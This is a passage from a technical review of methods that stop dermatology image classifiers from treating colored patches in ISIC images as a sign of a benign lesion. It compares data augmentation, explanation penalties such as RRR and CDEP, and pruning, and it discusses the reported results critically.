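A new last layer can change how much a mixed feature counts, but not what the feature responds to. DFR also had few features left to correct for the patch, because it set 96 percent of the weights to zero, compared with 65 percent on Waterbirds. A ResNet50 feeds 2,048 features into its last layer, so only about 80 remained in use. The evidence for mixed features consists of example images, not a count, and the team warns that such maps may be inaccurate.

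### Group DRO with pasted images

Le and colleagues also used pasted images with Group DRO in their 2024 paper on pruning. The table compares Group DRO's results, in percent, with those of ERM and two versions of last-layer retraining.

| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 86.9 | 34.4 |
| Group DRO, with pasted images | 87.7 | 59.0 |
| Last layer retrained on class-balanced images, none pasted | 74.1 | 48.8 |
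| DFR, with pasted images | 87.4 | 77.7 |

With the fourth group filled, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by almost 25 points without lowering average accuracy. When Heo and colleagues ran it on only three groups, worst-group accuracy rose by less than 3 points and average accuracy fell by almost 11. The networks and test groups differ too much for a direct comparison, but the contrast is what we would expect if the missing images were the main obstacle.

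Even so, Group DRO misclassified 41 percent of its worst group. The paper doesn't report how many pasted images it trained on. The listed training split has no patched cancers, and the validation split has 60. If Group DRO trained on only those 60, they were a near-empty group among more than 13,000 images, and the network could have memorized them.

The DFR row almost certainly repeats the 2023 result, which came from a different base model. The row's worst-group figure of 77.7 is the 2023 experiment's accuracy on benign lesions without a patch.

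DFR's 19-point lead over Group DRO is therefore not a fair comparison of the two methods. The class-balanced retraining row doesn't have this problem, since the earlier paper has no corresponding numbers. That row suggests that retraining the last layer without any patched cancers helps somewhat but greatly reduces average accuracy.

### Traces of pasting as a new shortcut

In the 2023 retraining set, every pasted patch lay beside a cancer and every original patch lay beside a mole. A network could therefore have identified the patched cancers by a cut edge or a slight mismatch in lighting. The test images were made with the same pasting method, so a network that relied on such traces would also do well on the test but could miss a cancer photographed with a real patch.

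DFR may have learned such a shortcut on ISIC, but neither paper by Le and colleagues tests for it. The accuracies are consistent with this explanation, since a pasted patch made cancers easier to recognize, while almost 96 percent of the moles with original patches were still classified as benign.

The new layer could also have produced these numbers by treating any patch as a sign of cancer, and children's skin or the SONIC camera as a stronger sign of a mole. The moles with original patches came from SONIC and the cancers did not. Pasting patches onto the roughly 280 SONIC images with no visible patch would help decide between the two explanations. If the network then called these moles malignant, the traces would be the likely cause, because the skin and the camera would be the same as before.

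Networks do pick up traces of pasting in other tasks. In *Cut, Paste and Learn*, Dwibedi, Misra and Hebert (2017) trained a network to find household objects, using pictures of rooms with cutouts of the objects pasted in. They compared several ways of blending the cutouts' edges and tested the network on real photographs of kitchens. They measured detection quality by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100.

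| Blending in the training images | Score on real photographs |
|---|---|
| None | 65.9 |
| Blurred edges | 68.9 |
| Poisson blending, which also adjusts the lighting | 58.4 |
| A mixture of methods | 72.4 |
| A mixture, with each scene repeated under different blending | 73.7 |

When a scene is repeated with only the blending changed, learning the edges of the pasted object doesn't help the network. Using a single blending method was less reliable, and Poisson blending gave worse results than no blending. For skin images, this suggests making several copies of each image that differ only in how the pasted patch is blended.

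Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023), in *From Fake to Real*, studied the problem for fully generated images. Let Y be the label, B the artifact status and G whether an image is real or generated. They prove that if the artifact is unevenly distributed between the classes in a certain way, then

$$P(Y\mid B,G)\neq P(Y)$$

however many generated images one adds. The reason is that the real images stay as they were. ISIC just misses the theorem's condition, which would require patches beside more than half of the benign lesions. The conclusion holds there anyway, because the share of cancers among lesions with an original patch remains zero.

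Qraitem and colleagues found that mixing generated and real images helped less than training on balanced generated images first and real ones afterwards. On a dataset of dogs and birds in different surroundings, worst-group accuracy on real images was 30.6 percent without generated images. Filling up the smaller groups with generated images raised it to 59.5 percent, and adding a balanced generated set raised it to 48.9 percent. Training in two stages, with the generated images first, raised it to 72.6 percent, while reversing the order gave 59.6 percent.

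Training in separate stages is less promising when a group is empty. The second stage would again contain thousands of moles with patches and no cancers with patches, so the network could relearn the shortcut. In the tests of two-stage training, even the most biased datasets had one image in a thousand that broke the pattern. Group DRO could treat real and pasted patches as different groups, but the group of cancers with real patches would still be empty.

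### Pasting onto both classes

The obvious control is to paste patches onto benign lesions too, so that traces of pasting no longer reveal the diagnosis. Its effect depends on what happens to the original patched images. The table assumes that both classes get the same number of pasted patches.

| Design | Malignant share, original patches | Malignant share, pasted patches |
|---|---|---|
| Paste onto cancers only | 0% | 100% |
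| Paste onto both classes, keep the originals | 0% | 50% |
| Paste onto both classes, leave out the originals | no images | 50% |

If the original images stay, a network that can tell original patches from pasted ones can still learn that an original patch means a mole. Leaving those images out prevents this, but it also removes nearly all the images of children's skin and the images from the SONIC camera. Rieger and colleagues had found that deleting these images didn't lower scores on ordinary tests.

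Mikołajczyk-Bareła, Ferlin and Grochowski (2023), in *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation*, tested randomly inserting other artifacts, either rulers or black frames (dark corners or edges), into skin images of both classes during training. In the roughly 4,000 images they compiled labels for, 26 percent of the malignant lesions and 5 percent of the benign ones had a frame. Rulers were more evenly spread, at 29 and 21 percent respectively.

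To measure the effect, they inserted an artifact into every test image and counted how many predictions changed. The test frames and rulers differed from the ones used in training. The table shows results, in percent, for ordinary training and for training with the artifact inserted into half of the images. F1 is measured on the unedited test images.

| Network | Artifact | Changed, ordinary | Changed, with insertion | F1, ordinary | F1, with insertion |
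|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | frame | 25.6 | 0.7 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| EfficientNet-B2 | frame | 6.7 | 4.1 | 86.6 | 79.1 |
| ViT | frame | 66.6 | 2.1 | 88.9 | 90.2 |
| DenseNet121 | ruler | 1.9 | 1.2 | 89.6 | 88.9 |
| EfficientNet-B2 | ruler | 2.3 | 2.1 | 87.9 | 89.0 |
| ViT | ruler | 2.5 | 0.5 | 88.9 | 80.3 |

Frames had a very large effect on two of the ordinary networks, and random insertion removed almost all of it. Rulers had a smaller effect to remove. With insertion, F1 fell by 7 to 9 points in two of the six cases and barely changed or rose in the others. The losses showed no clear pattern by network or artifact, so it's hard to tell whether insertion or chance differences between training runs caused them.

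Neither artifact leaves a group empty, so the experiment doesn't show how well insertion would work for colored patches. If every lesion without a patch in the 2023 training split of Le and colleagues had a 50 percent chance of getting one, about 8 percent of the patched lesions would be malignant, compared with 20 percent of the unpatched ones. The patch would go from a perfect sign of a mole to a weak one, provided the network can't distinguish pasted patches from originals.

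Testing a model on separate pasted patches doesn't rule out that it relies on their cut edges. Nauta and colleagues painted the real patches out of SONIC images, which gives a partial check. For cancers, such a test requires new photographs.

### Generating the surroundings

An image generator can redraw everything around a lesion, which avoids a cut edge around the artifact. Jin and colleagues' MaskMedPaint works this way. It assumes a large labeled collection and about 100 unlabeled images from the setting where the classifier should work.

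The team first fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, a general image generator, on the labeled skin images, with the diagnosis in the text prompt. They then removed the lesions from the unlabeled images and taught the generator to associate a made-up label with the remaining backgrounds. Finally, they masked the lesion in each labeled image and had the generator fill in the rest in the style of those backgrounds. They trained the classifier on the original and edited images together.

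The unlabeled images in the ruler experiment were 50 malignant lesions without a ruler and 50 benign lesions with one. Accuracies are in percent, and the right-hand column is the mean of the other two.

| Training images | Test images that follow the pattern | Test images that break it | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 93.0 | 14.6 | 53.8 |
| Everything outside the lesion masked | 67.1 | 38.5 | 52.8 |
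| ALIA, a generator with automatic text prompts and no mask | 94.0 | 10.6 | 52.3 |
| MaskMedPaint | 74.6 | 34.4 | 54.5 |
| Real images from all four groups | 62.8 | 74.2 | 68.5 |

MaskMedPaint gained about 20 points on the images that break the pattern and lost about 18 on those that follow it. It made the network rely less on rulers but hardly better at telling melanomas from other lesions. Simply masking the skin had much the same effect. Both methods still did worse than random guessing on the images that break the pattern.

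As measured by a separate classifier, the generator added rulers to only 39.3 percent of the benign images and removed them from only 46.9 percent of the malignant ones, which was too few to remove the link between rulers and malignancy. If the team made one edited image for each original, 77 percent of the malignant training images still had a ruler, compared with 20 percent of the benign ones. Generating more images and keeping only those with the intended change would weaken the link further.

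In the chest X-ray experiment, the training and test images came from different hospitals. The team trained on 1,408 images from MIMIC-CXR and redrew them in the style of the NIH collection. On NIH images, the AUC averaged over five labels rose from 0.490 to 0.546, which is still close to chance.

A real image helped far more than a generated one. On a version of Waterbirds with two empty groups, adding 2,500 generated images helped about as much as 100 real ones, and 5,000 helped only slightly more. The generator tended to memorize its training images when it had only 10 to 20 unlabeled ones to learn from. Jin and colleagues advise collecting real images whenever possible.

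Trying this method on colored patches would not require unlabeled cancers. The generator learns only from backgrounds, so it could learn the patches from SONIC's benign images and then paint them, along with SONIC-like skin, around a melanoma. This would carry over more of SONIC's distinctive features than pasting a patch does, but the lesion would keep the sharpness and scale of its original photograph.

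### Newer generators

*SAGE* (2026) also uses generated images and needs no group labels. Its ISIC test covers subtler artifacts, such as hair and gel bubbles. It reached an AUC of 57.8 percent, compared with 38.9 for ERM and 36.4 for Group DRO. Both baselines are below chance, so the test images probably reverse the pattern in the training data. DISC, an earlier method that also needs no group labels, reached 55.1 percent. The two results have standard deviations of 3.3 and 2.3 points, so they are hard to tell apart, and both are only a little better than chance.

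Some generators change the object and leave the surroundings alone. *DDB* (2025) does this with everyday photographs, for example by replacing a dog with a cat so that the cat appears beside things usually seen with dogs. *RoentMod* (2025) adds signs of disease to a chest X-ray while preserving the rest of the image. It combines two existing tools without further training. Radiologists evaluated the edited images, and classifiers trained on them relied less on one disease as a shortcut for predicting another.

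*RoentMod* wasn't tested on drains or other devices, but its approach has one advantage for filling an empty group. Adding a melanoma to a SONIC image would keep the real patch, the child's skin and the original camera, all of which occur only with benign lesions. However, the generator would have to draw the melanoma, and any mistake would teach the classifier a false sign of cancer. The generator would also have to redraw benign lesions, because otherwise every generated lesion in the training set would be malignant.

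## Penalizing the model for using the artifact

Discarding the patched images or painting over the patches leaves a classifier with no patches to train on, so training can't correct how it responds to patches in new images. Penalty methods keep the patched images and add a mask to each, marking the patch's pixels. The mask adds information that the ISIC labels don't contain, namely that the diagnosis doesn't depend on those pixels.

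Labeled images of malignant lesions with a patch would have taught the network the same fact, because it would have misclassified them if it relied on the patch. With a mask, the loss increases whenever the patch influences the network's output for a mole, even if the output is correct.

### Prediction loss and explanation loss

Let $m_i$ be the mask of image i, with a value of 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. The training target is then

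$$\min_\theta\;\underbrace{\sum_i \ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)}_{\text{prediction loss}}+\lambda\underbrace{\sum_i R(\theta;x_i,m_i)}_{\text{explanation loss}}.$$

R measures how strongly the masked pixels influence the output, and λ sets the weight given to R. The name "explanation loss" comes from the methods that compute R, which researchers originally developed to explain a network's predictions.

Two hypothetical classifiers, A and B, fit the training set equally well, although A relies on the patch and B on the lesion. The explanation loss can favor B over A. If the patches were removed, A would give many of the moles a higher malignancy probability, while B's output would stay the same.

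The penalty also addresses the problem that remained after inpainting. In the simplified classifier with one trainable layer, a patch changes the score by w·δ, and no training step pushed that product toward zero. The penalty pushes it toward zero using the thousands of masked patches in the training set.

All the masks belong to benign images, however, so the penalty affects cancers only indirectly. Removing a patch's effect on moles also removes it on cancers if the patch lowers the malignancy score by the same amount for every lesion, but some of the effect on cancers may remain if it varies by lesion. The masks also don't cover the other features that set SONIC images apart.

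The penalty also depends on accurate masks. A mask that is too small leaves the rim of the patch unpenalized, and one that is too large penalizes the network for using real skin. Wegley and colleagues had to correct both kinds of error in their masks of dark borders.

### Penalizing the input gradient

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez introduced the gradient penalty known as RRR in *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017). Heo and colleagues call it Grad-Reg. The input gradient contains one number per pixel, which shows how fast the output would change if that pixel changed slightly. RRR squares these numbers inside the mask and adds them up. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) gives the penalty as

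$$R_{\text{RRR}}=\sum_d\Bigl(m_d\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_d}\sum_k\log\hat y_k\Bigr)^2,$$

where d runs over the pixel values and $\hat y_k$ is the predicted probability of class k. It also passes on the advice to choose λ so that the two losses have the same order of magnitude.

Other versions of the penalty use the gradient of a different output. The choice matters for patched moles because networks classify them confidently. Let p be the malignancy probability and s the slope of its log-odds with respect to one patch pixel. With two classes, the derivative in the formula above is (1 − 2p)s. If the penalty instead uses the gradient of the ordinary loss, the derivative for a benign image is ps. For a mole with p = 0.01, these are 0.98s and 0.01s. After squaring, the second penalty is almost 10,000 times smaller for the same reliance on the patch.

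Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *Reveal to Revise*, avoid this problem by using the predicted class's score before it is converted to a probability. They also divide by the length of the whole gradient, so the penalty depends on how much of the gradient lies inside the mask. Their stated reason was that large variation in the gradients made training unstable.

### Penalizing the patch's contribution

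CDEP, the method of Rieger and colleagues, uses contextual decomposition instead of gradients. This technique splits a network's output g(x) into two parts,

$$g(x)=\beta(x)+\gamma(x),$$

where β is the contribution of a chosen set of pixels and γ is everything else. The calculation follows the image through the network and splits the result of each layer in turn. For a layer that only multiplies its inputs by weights, the split is simple: the weighted patch pixels go into β and the other pixels into γ. Nonlinear layers need an extra rule for dividing their output.

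For a patch, the desired contribution is zero, so the penalty is the absolute size of β:

$$R_{\text{CDEP}}=\lVert\beta(x_{\text{patch}})-0\rVert_1.$$

RRR differentiates a gradient, which takes extra memory and computation through the whole network. CDEP needs only an ordinary forward and backward pass, and developers can freeze the early layers to reduce both further. Without frozen layers, CDEP isn't necessarily faster than RRR. On a small digit dataset, one pass through the training images took 4.7 seconds without a penalty, 11.2 with RRR and 17.1 with CDEP.

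### Training on the worst change inside the mask

Heo and colleagues change the patch pixels during training and require the network to keep the correct answer. Their objective for each image is

$$\ell(\theta;x,y)+\alpha\max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty\le\kappa}\ell(\theta;x+\epsilon\odot m,\,y).$$

Here ε is a change to the pixels, multiplying it by the mask m confines it to the patch, and κ is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. The number α sets the weight of this second term.

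The exact worst change is too hard to compute for a large network, so the version called PGD-Ex approximates it by projected gradient descent. It repeatedly shifts the patch pixels in the direction that raises the loss and cuts any change larger than κ back to κ. After seven steps, the network trains on the altered image with its original label. The limit κ has to be large enough to make a patch look like skin, or the network may learn to ignore only small changes in the patch's color.

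A related method, IBP-Ex, calculates a range that must contain the network's output for every allowed change and trains on the worst end of that range. This gives a guarantee that PGD-Ex lacks, but the ranges become too wide to be useful in large networks. On ISIC, Grad-Reg took 2.3 times as long to train as ERM, IBP-Ex took 2.2 times as long, PGD-Ex took 4.9 times as long, and PGD-Ex combined with Grad-Reg took 7.0 times as long.

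### Why a zero gradient isn't enough

*Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) notes that a gradient describes a network's behavior only for images close to the one it was calculated on. Adding or removing a patch changes an image a lot, and a network can be insensitive to small changes in a patch but still react strongly to its presence.

Suppose a patch fades in gradually, with s = 0 for bare skin and s = 1 for the full patch, and changes the log-odds of malignancy by

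$$h(s)=-5\,(3s^2-2s^3),\qquad h'(s)=-30\,s(1-s).$$

The slope is zero at both ends, so a gradient penalty on images with a full patch has no effect. Yet adding the patch lowers the log-odds of malignancy by 5, which would reduce a cancer's predicted probability of malignancy from 0.80 to 0.03.

Heo and colleagues demonstrate the problem with points in a plane. The horizontal coordinate determines the label, and the network should ignore the vertical one. They trained a small network with Grad-Reg, and its decision boundary ran vertically near each training point but curved in between, so moving a point up or down could change its predicted label. A strong penalty on large parameters straightened the boundary by making the whole function smoother. IBP-Ex produced a nearly vertical boundary without that penalty.

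They also prove a version of this for Gaussian process regression, a method that fits smooth curves to data. Even if the slope in the irrelevant direction is zero at every training point, the prediction can change elsewhere unless the function is very smooth overall. With robust training, the change is at most

$$2\,C\,r\,\delta_{\max}f_{\max},$$

where r is small for smooth functions, $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest change in the irrelevant feature and $f_{\max}$ is the largest function value. C measures the gaps in training: it is the greatest distance, along the irrelevant feature, from any input to one that the network already handles well. Better coverage shrinks C, so the function doesn't have to be as smooth. This matters for skin lesions because a very smooth network may miss fine details of the pigment.

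Robust training has its own weakness when the mask covers many pixels. Heo and colleagues analyze a linear model with D irrelevant features that reveal the label exactly and one relevant feature with a noise variance of 1/K. If training adds random noise to the irrelevant features, the relevant one gets a weight of

$$\frac{K}{K+D}.$$

For K = 10, this is 0.91 with one irrelevant feature but only 0.09 with 100. The model can average out the noise across many irrelevant features, and a patch has thousands of pixels. PGD-Ex searches for harmful changes instead of adding random ones, but the search also gets harder with more pixels.

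Combining the two approaches can help a lot. On Decoy-MNIST, where a patch of color reveals the digit's label, Grad-Reg alone reached an average accuracy of 72.5 percent and PGD-Ex alone reached 67.6 percent, but together they reached 96.9 percent. Grad-Reg alone weakened the network's response to both the digit and the color, while PGD-Ex alone preserved the response to the digit but left more of the response to the color.

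### Results on the existing ISIC groups

Rieger and colleagues also trained VGG16 with RRR and with CDEP, and compared both with their ordinary ISIC classifier.

| Training | AUC, images without patches | F1, images without patches | AUC, all images | F1, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| RRR | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

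CDEP did slightly better than ordinary training on every measure. But discarding the patched training images achieved much of the same gain on images without patches. CDEP removes only the shortcut that the masks cover, and its network still used rulers.

Rieger and colleagues conclude from the low RRR scores that penalizing gradients makes it harder for the model to learn relevant features. The training settings are another likely cause of those scores. Memory limits forced them to use batches of 16 images for RRR, and they lowered the learning rate to 0.00001, a thousandth of the usual rate, because higher rates caused numerical errors. They couldn't search widely for better settings.

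Heo and colleagues trained their small network from scratch. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs, with standard deviations for the worst group. The worst group can differ between runs, so the worst-group average may be lower than the average for any single group.

| Training | Benign without patch | Benign with patch | Malignant without patch | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
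| ERM | 55.9 | 96.5 | 79.6 | 55.9 ± 2.3 |
| Grad-Reg | 67.1 | 99.0 | 63.2 | 60.2 ± 7.4 |
| CDEP | 72.1 | 98.9 | 62.2 | 60.9 ± 3.0 |
| Random noise in the mask | 62.3 | 97.8 | 71.0 | 55.2 ± 6.6 |
| PGD-Ex | 65.4 | 99.0 | 71.7 | 64.4 ± 4.3 |
| IBP-Ex | 68.4 | 98.5 | 67.7 | 64.2 ± 1.2 |
| PGD-Ex with Grad-Reg | 69.6 | 98.8 | 70.4 | 67.5 ± 1.1 |

PGD-Ex with Grad-Reg raised worst-group accuracy by almost 12 points over ERM, compared with less than 3 for Group DRO. Much of this gain came from reducing one kind of error while increasing another. CDEP raised accuracy on benign lesions without a patch by 16.2 points and lowered it on malignant ones by 17.4. The mean of these two accuracies was 67.8 percent for ERM, 67.2 for CDEP and 70.0 for PGD-Ex with Grad-Reg, so the networks became little or no better at distinguishing benign from malignant lesions without a patch.

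Either a higher threshold for calling a lesion malignant or a network that had stopped using the patch would produce the same kind of trade-off. Cancer is more common among unpatched lesions than among all lesions, so a network that uses the patch can treat its absence as a weak sign of cancer. A network that ignores the patch should therefore call fewer unpatched lesions malignant. Heo and colleagues interpret the smaller gap between the two groups as a sign of less reliance on the patch, but a change of threshold could also explain the accuracies.

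They also tested some networks more directly, by replacing the patches in benign images with a uniform color similar to skin.

| Training | Accuracy with patch | Accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-Ex | 99.0 ± 0.3 | 62.2 ± 17.0 |
| IBP-Ex | 98.5 ± 1.0 | 81.6 ± 16.5 |
| IBP-Ex with Grad-Reg | 99.6 ± 0.2 | 82.5 ± 9.5 |

A network that didn't use the patches should have made nearly the same predictions. The PGD-Ex network lost 37 points, although its training was meant to make it insensitive to these pixels. The results vary a lot between runs, and the uniform fill may itself be an unusual input for the network. The test also has no figure for ERM, so it doesn't show how much the training had reduced reliance on the patch.

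Neither study tested malignant lesions with a patch, so the two comparisons don't show what the penalties do for the empty group.

### Why the studies disagree about CDEP

CDEP clearly beat RRR in the study by Rieger and colleagues, but not in the study by Heo and colleagues. In the latter, CDEP's worst-group accuracy was 60.9 percent and Grad-Reg's was 60.2 percent, a difference well within the variation between runs. CDEP's average accuracy was 3 points lower than Grad-Reg's.

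Heo and colleagues point to differences in the networks and measures. Rieger and colleagues started from a network pretrained on other images, which had useful features for contextual decomposition to use. They also reported AUC and F1. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it doesn't reflect the kind of trade-off that raised CDEP's worst-group accuracy. The poor settings for RRR probably explain much of the remaining difference, since they make CDEP look better by comparison.

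How well a penalty works also depends on the kind of artifact. When Rieger and colleagues tested digits with a small gray patch in one corner, CDEP reached 97.2 percent and RRR 99.0 percent. Heo and colleagues used a harder version of Decoy-MNIST, in which the color that reveals the label fills half the image and changes sides at random. CDEP reached only 14.5 percent on this version, slightly less than ERM.

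### Tests with pasted patches

Pahde and colleagues came closer to testing the empty group. They trained networks to distinguish the eight diagnoses in the 2019 ISIC data, then trained the final layer for ten more passes with RRR or CDEP. For the test, they pasted colored patches cut from some images into others. The F1 scores are in percent.

| Network | Penalty | Original images | Images with pasted patches | Drop |
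|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | none | 73.9 | 59.7 | 14.2 |
| VGG16 | RRR | 71.8 | 64.2 | 7.6 |
| VGG16 | CDEP | 73.9 | 62.8 | 11.1 |
| ResNet-18 | none | 79.1 | 68.2 | 10.9 |
| ResNet-18 | RRR | 79.7 | 70.4 | 9.3 |
| ResNet-18 | CDEP | 75.9 | 71.5 | 4.4 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | none | 81.8 | 72.2 | 9.6 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | RRR | 81.3 | 74.0 | 7.3 |

Every penalty reduced the performance drop caused by pasted patches but did not eliminate it. Some of the remaining drop may come from patches that cover part of a lesion. The evidence also suggests that heatmaps can overstate how well a penalty works. In VGG16, RRR cut the share of importance assigned to the patch by more than two thirds, from 45.5 to 14.3 percent, but cut the drop in F1 by only about half.

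These scores combine all eight diagnoses, including the common moles that had patches in training. They show that the penalties make networks more robust to patches in general, but they don't measure how many melanomas a network would still miss.

The team produced the masks by estimating a direction in the network's internal features that corresponds to patches and tracing it back to pixels. This saves a lot of manual work, but errors in how the network represents patches carry over into the masks.

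### Penalties without pixel masks

Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, apply the penalty to such a direction itself. If a(x) is the list of features at some layer, f̃ is the rest of the network and h is the artifact's direction, their method, RR-ClArC, uses

$$R=\bigl(\nabla_a\tilde f(a(x))\cdot h\bigr)^2.$$

This penalty requires a label for each image saying whether it contains the artifact, but no mask. It also works for artifacts that spread across the whole image, such as a change in brightness, where a mask would cover the lesion too.

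On ISIC, the team hid a text message in the least significant bits of the pixel values of one class, then added it to every test image. VGG16's accuracy on these images was 34.9 percent without a penalty, 42.8 with RRR and 57.0 with RR-ClArC. On clean images, it was 76.2, 76.7 and 74.3 percent. The test favors RR-ClArC, because the mask for RRR had to cover the whole image. Collars in celebrity photographs have a clear location, and there the two methods were much closer, at 91.2 percent for RRR and 92.6 for RR-ClArC.

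With ISIC's colored patches, the direction this method estimates could also include the benign diagnosis and the other features of SONIC images. Penalizing the model for using that direction might then suppress real signs of a harmless mole. Comparing patched with unpatched benign images would at least keep the diagnosis out of the direction.

*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) tested RRR and RR-ClArC after adding a black circle, like the edge of a microscope's view, to 20 percent of the melanoma training images and to no other class. Before correction, a ResNet50 was 87 percent accurate on clean test images and 28 percent accurate when every image had the circle. Both penalties improved accuracy on the images with the circle, and RR-ClArC did best on this network. Because the groups "other diagnosis with circle" are empty, the experiment tests whether a penalty can compensate for missing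 images. But the circle causes false alarms for melanoma, whereas ISIC's patches cause missed cancers.

Choosing λ is harder outside such experiments. Too small a value has no effect, and too large a value suppresses useful features along with the artifact. A network that relies on the patch can score better on validation images from the ISIC archive, so tuning on them can select a λ that is too small.

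A study can also report the effect on cancers separately. *S²COPE* (2026) does this for a different remedy, which filters out training images with patches and retrains a simple classifier on a frozen model's output. When the researchers pasted patches into malignant test images that the classifier had classified correctly, it misclassified 74.9 percent of them before the filtering and 59.9 percent after. Running this test on a network trained with PGD-Ex and Grad-Reg would show how much of its improvement extends to cancers with a patch.

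## Correcting a network after training

A clinic may already have a classifier that relies on the patch, and training a new one takes time and computing power. Deep feature reweighting can correct such a network by retraining its last layer, but it needs images of cancers with a patch, real or pasted. The methods below do not need such images.

### Pruning half of the weights

Le and colleagues developed PRUSC, short for "pruning spurious correlations", which removes weights from a trained network. It builds on the observation that images with the same artifact tend to have similar features in the last hidden layer. The team used k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points, to sort the features of CelebA face images into eight clusters. The clusters separated men from women with a purity of 97.3 percent, although the network had trained only on hair color.

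PRUSC starts with the same clustering of the training images and doesn't require patch labels. If the network relies on the patch, the patched moles should end up in their own clusters.

The next step draws a subset, usually about a tenth of the training set, with the same number of images from each class. On ISIC that would be roughly 670 benign and 670 malignant images. A class dominates a cluster if at least 90 percent of the cluster's images belong to it. The subset includes every image in a cluster dominated by another class. The rest of each class's images come in equal numbers from each cluster it dominates and each mixed cluster, so a small cluster contributes as many images as a large one.

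PRUSC then decides which weights to keep. It leaves their values unchanged and learns a number π for each weight, which acts as the probability of keeping it. The training loss is

$$L=L_{\text{class}}+\alpha\sum_j\pi_j+\beta L_{\text{con}}.$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss, and the second favors removing weights. The third is a contrastive loss, which compares images with one another. For an image with features z, let $z_i^+$ be the features of images from the same class but other clusters, and $z_n^-$ those of images from its own cluster, whatever their class. With τ as a scale factor, the image contributes

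$$-\sum_i\log\frac{e^{z\cdot z_i^+/\tau}}{\sum_p e^{z\cdot z_p^+/\tau}+\sum_n e^{z\cdot z_n^-/\tau}}.$$

Suppose a patched mole has a scaled similarity of 3 to another patched mole and 1 to an unpatched mole. With only these two comparisons, its loss is 2.13. Swapping the two similarities lowers the loss to 0.13. Training therefore favors removing weights that make patched moles resemble each other and keeping weights that make them resemble unpatched moles.

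About half of the weights remain. In the last step, PRUSC trains them for a few more passes on the same subset, using only the classification loss.

The table shows the results on ISIC in percent, averaged over five runs. None of these methods trained on a cancer with a patch, and the test set had 821 cancers with pasted patches.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
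| ERM | 86.9 | 34.4 |
| DCWP | 86.4 | 45.1 |
| Last layer retrained on the same subset | 74.1 | 48.8 |
| PRUSC | 86.1 | 75.1 |

PRUSC more than doubled worst-group accuracy, but its baseline was far below the 65.0 percent in the team's 2023 experiment. PRUSC also outperformed Group DRO with pasted images, which reached 59.0 percent.

DCWP is an earlier pruning method that also uses a contrastive loss, but it looks for unusual images among those that an ordinary (ERM) network misclassifies. That network was about 99 percent accurate on its training images, so the team had to go back to earlier versions of it to find enough mistakes. On ISIC, those mistakes probably don't separate patched from unpatched images well, because a network that relies on patches gets nearly all patched moles right but also gets many unpatched lesions right.

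PRUSC changed average accuracy little, but it raised accuracy on patched cancers and lowered it on other images. If the average counts every test image equally, the ERM network misclassified about 450 of the 6,742 images outside the group of patched cancers, and PRUSC misclassified roughly 850 or more, so accuracy on these images fell from 93 percent to at most 87. Some of the gain on patched cancers may therefore come from calling more lesions malignant, which a class-balanced subset encourages. That can't be the whole explanation, because retraining the last layer on the same subset improved accuracy on patched cancers much less and lowered average accuracy far more.

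### How pruning could help an unseen group

In the simplified classifier used earlier to explain why inpainting falls short, a patch changes an image's features by δ and its malignancy score by w·δ. A penalty on the output makes the network respond less to δ, while PRUSC can shrink δ itself by removing the weights that carry information about the patch. If a patch changes the features of melanomas and moles in the same way, pruning shrinks the change in both. The last layer would then receive nearly the same features for a melanoma with or without a patch, even though the network never trained on melanomas with patches.

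The contrastive loss doesn't guarantee that the pruned network ignores patches. The remaining weights could turn every patch into a general sign of a harmless lesion, which would also mix patched moles with other moles. Both losses would be low, but a cancer with a patch would be grouped with the moles too. The ISIC result suggests that this didn't happen for most patched cancers, but Le and colleagues don't show why. They plan to study what information the pruned networks keep.

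They tested the parts of the method only on CelebA, where the ordinary network had a worst-group accuracy of about 50 percent.

| Version | Worst-group accuracy on CelebA (%) |
|---|---|
| PRUSC | 89.6 |
| Without the final training | 43.7 |
| Without the contrastive loss | 41.8 |
| Without pruning, all weights retrained on the subset | 78.9 |
| Without pruning, last layer retrained on the subset | 79.5 |
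| Gender labels instead of clusters | 84.8 |

In PRUSC, pruning alone didn't help, and retraining on the subset without any pruning gave most of the improvement. CelebA does have images of blond men, though, and PRUSC's sampling favors such exceptions.

On ISIC, the subset contains patched moles but no patched cancers, so the final training could teach the network the shortcut again. The main open question about the method is why this apparently didn't happen. Repeating the CelebA comparison on ISIC would help answer it, as would reporting accuracy on the same cancers with and without a pasted patch.

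### Removing the direction of the patch

Another family of methods looks for the patch in the network's activations, the numbers that one of its layers computes from an image. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2019) introduced two such methods under the name Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC). RR-ClArC, the penalty on a direction described in the previous section, is a later member of the family.

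All of them need an estimate of the direction in which a patch shifts the activations. With one empty group, a developer can compare patched and unpatched moles:

$$v\;\propto\;\bar a_{\text{benign, patch}}-\bar a_{\text{benign, no patch}},$$

where ā is the average activation of a group and v has length one. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, explain that the comparison has to stay within one class to keep the diagnosis out of the direction.

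Anders and colleagues instead trained a linear classifier to separate images with and without the artifact, and used its weights as the direction. These weights can point in a different direction from the shift the artifact causes. Suppose a patch raises only the first of two activations, but both contain the same random noise. The best classifier subtracts the second activation from the first to cancel the noise, so its weights point along (1, −1), although the patch shifts activations along (1, 0).

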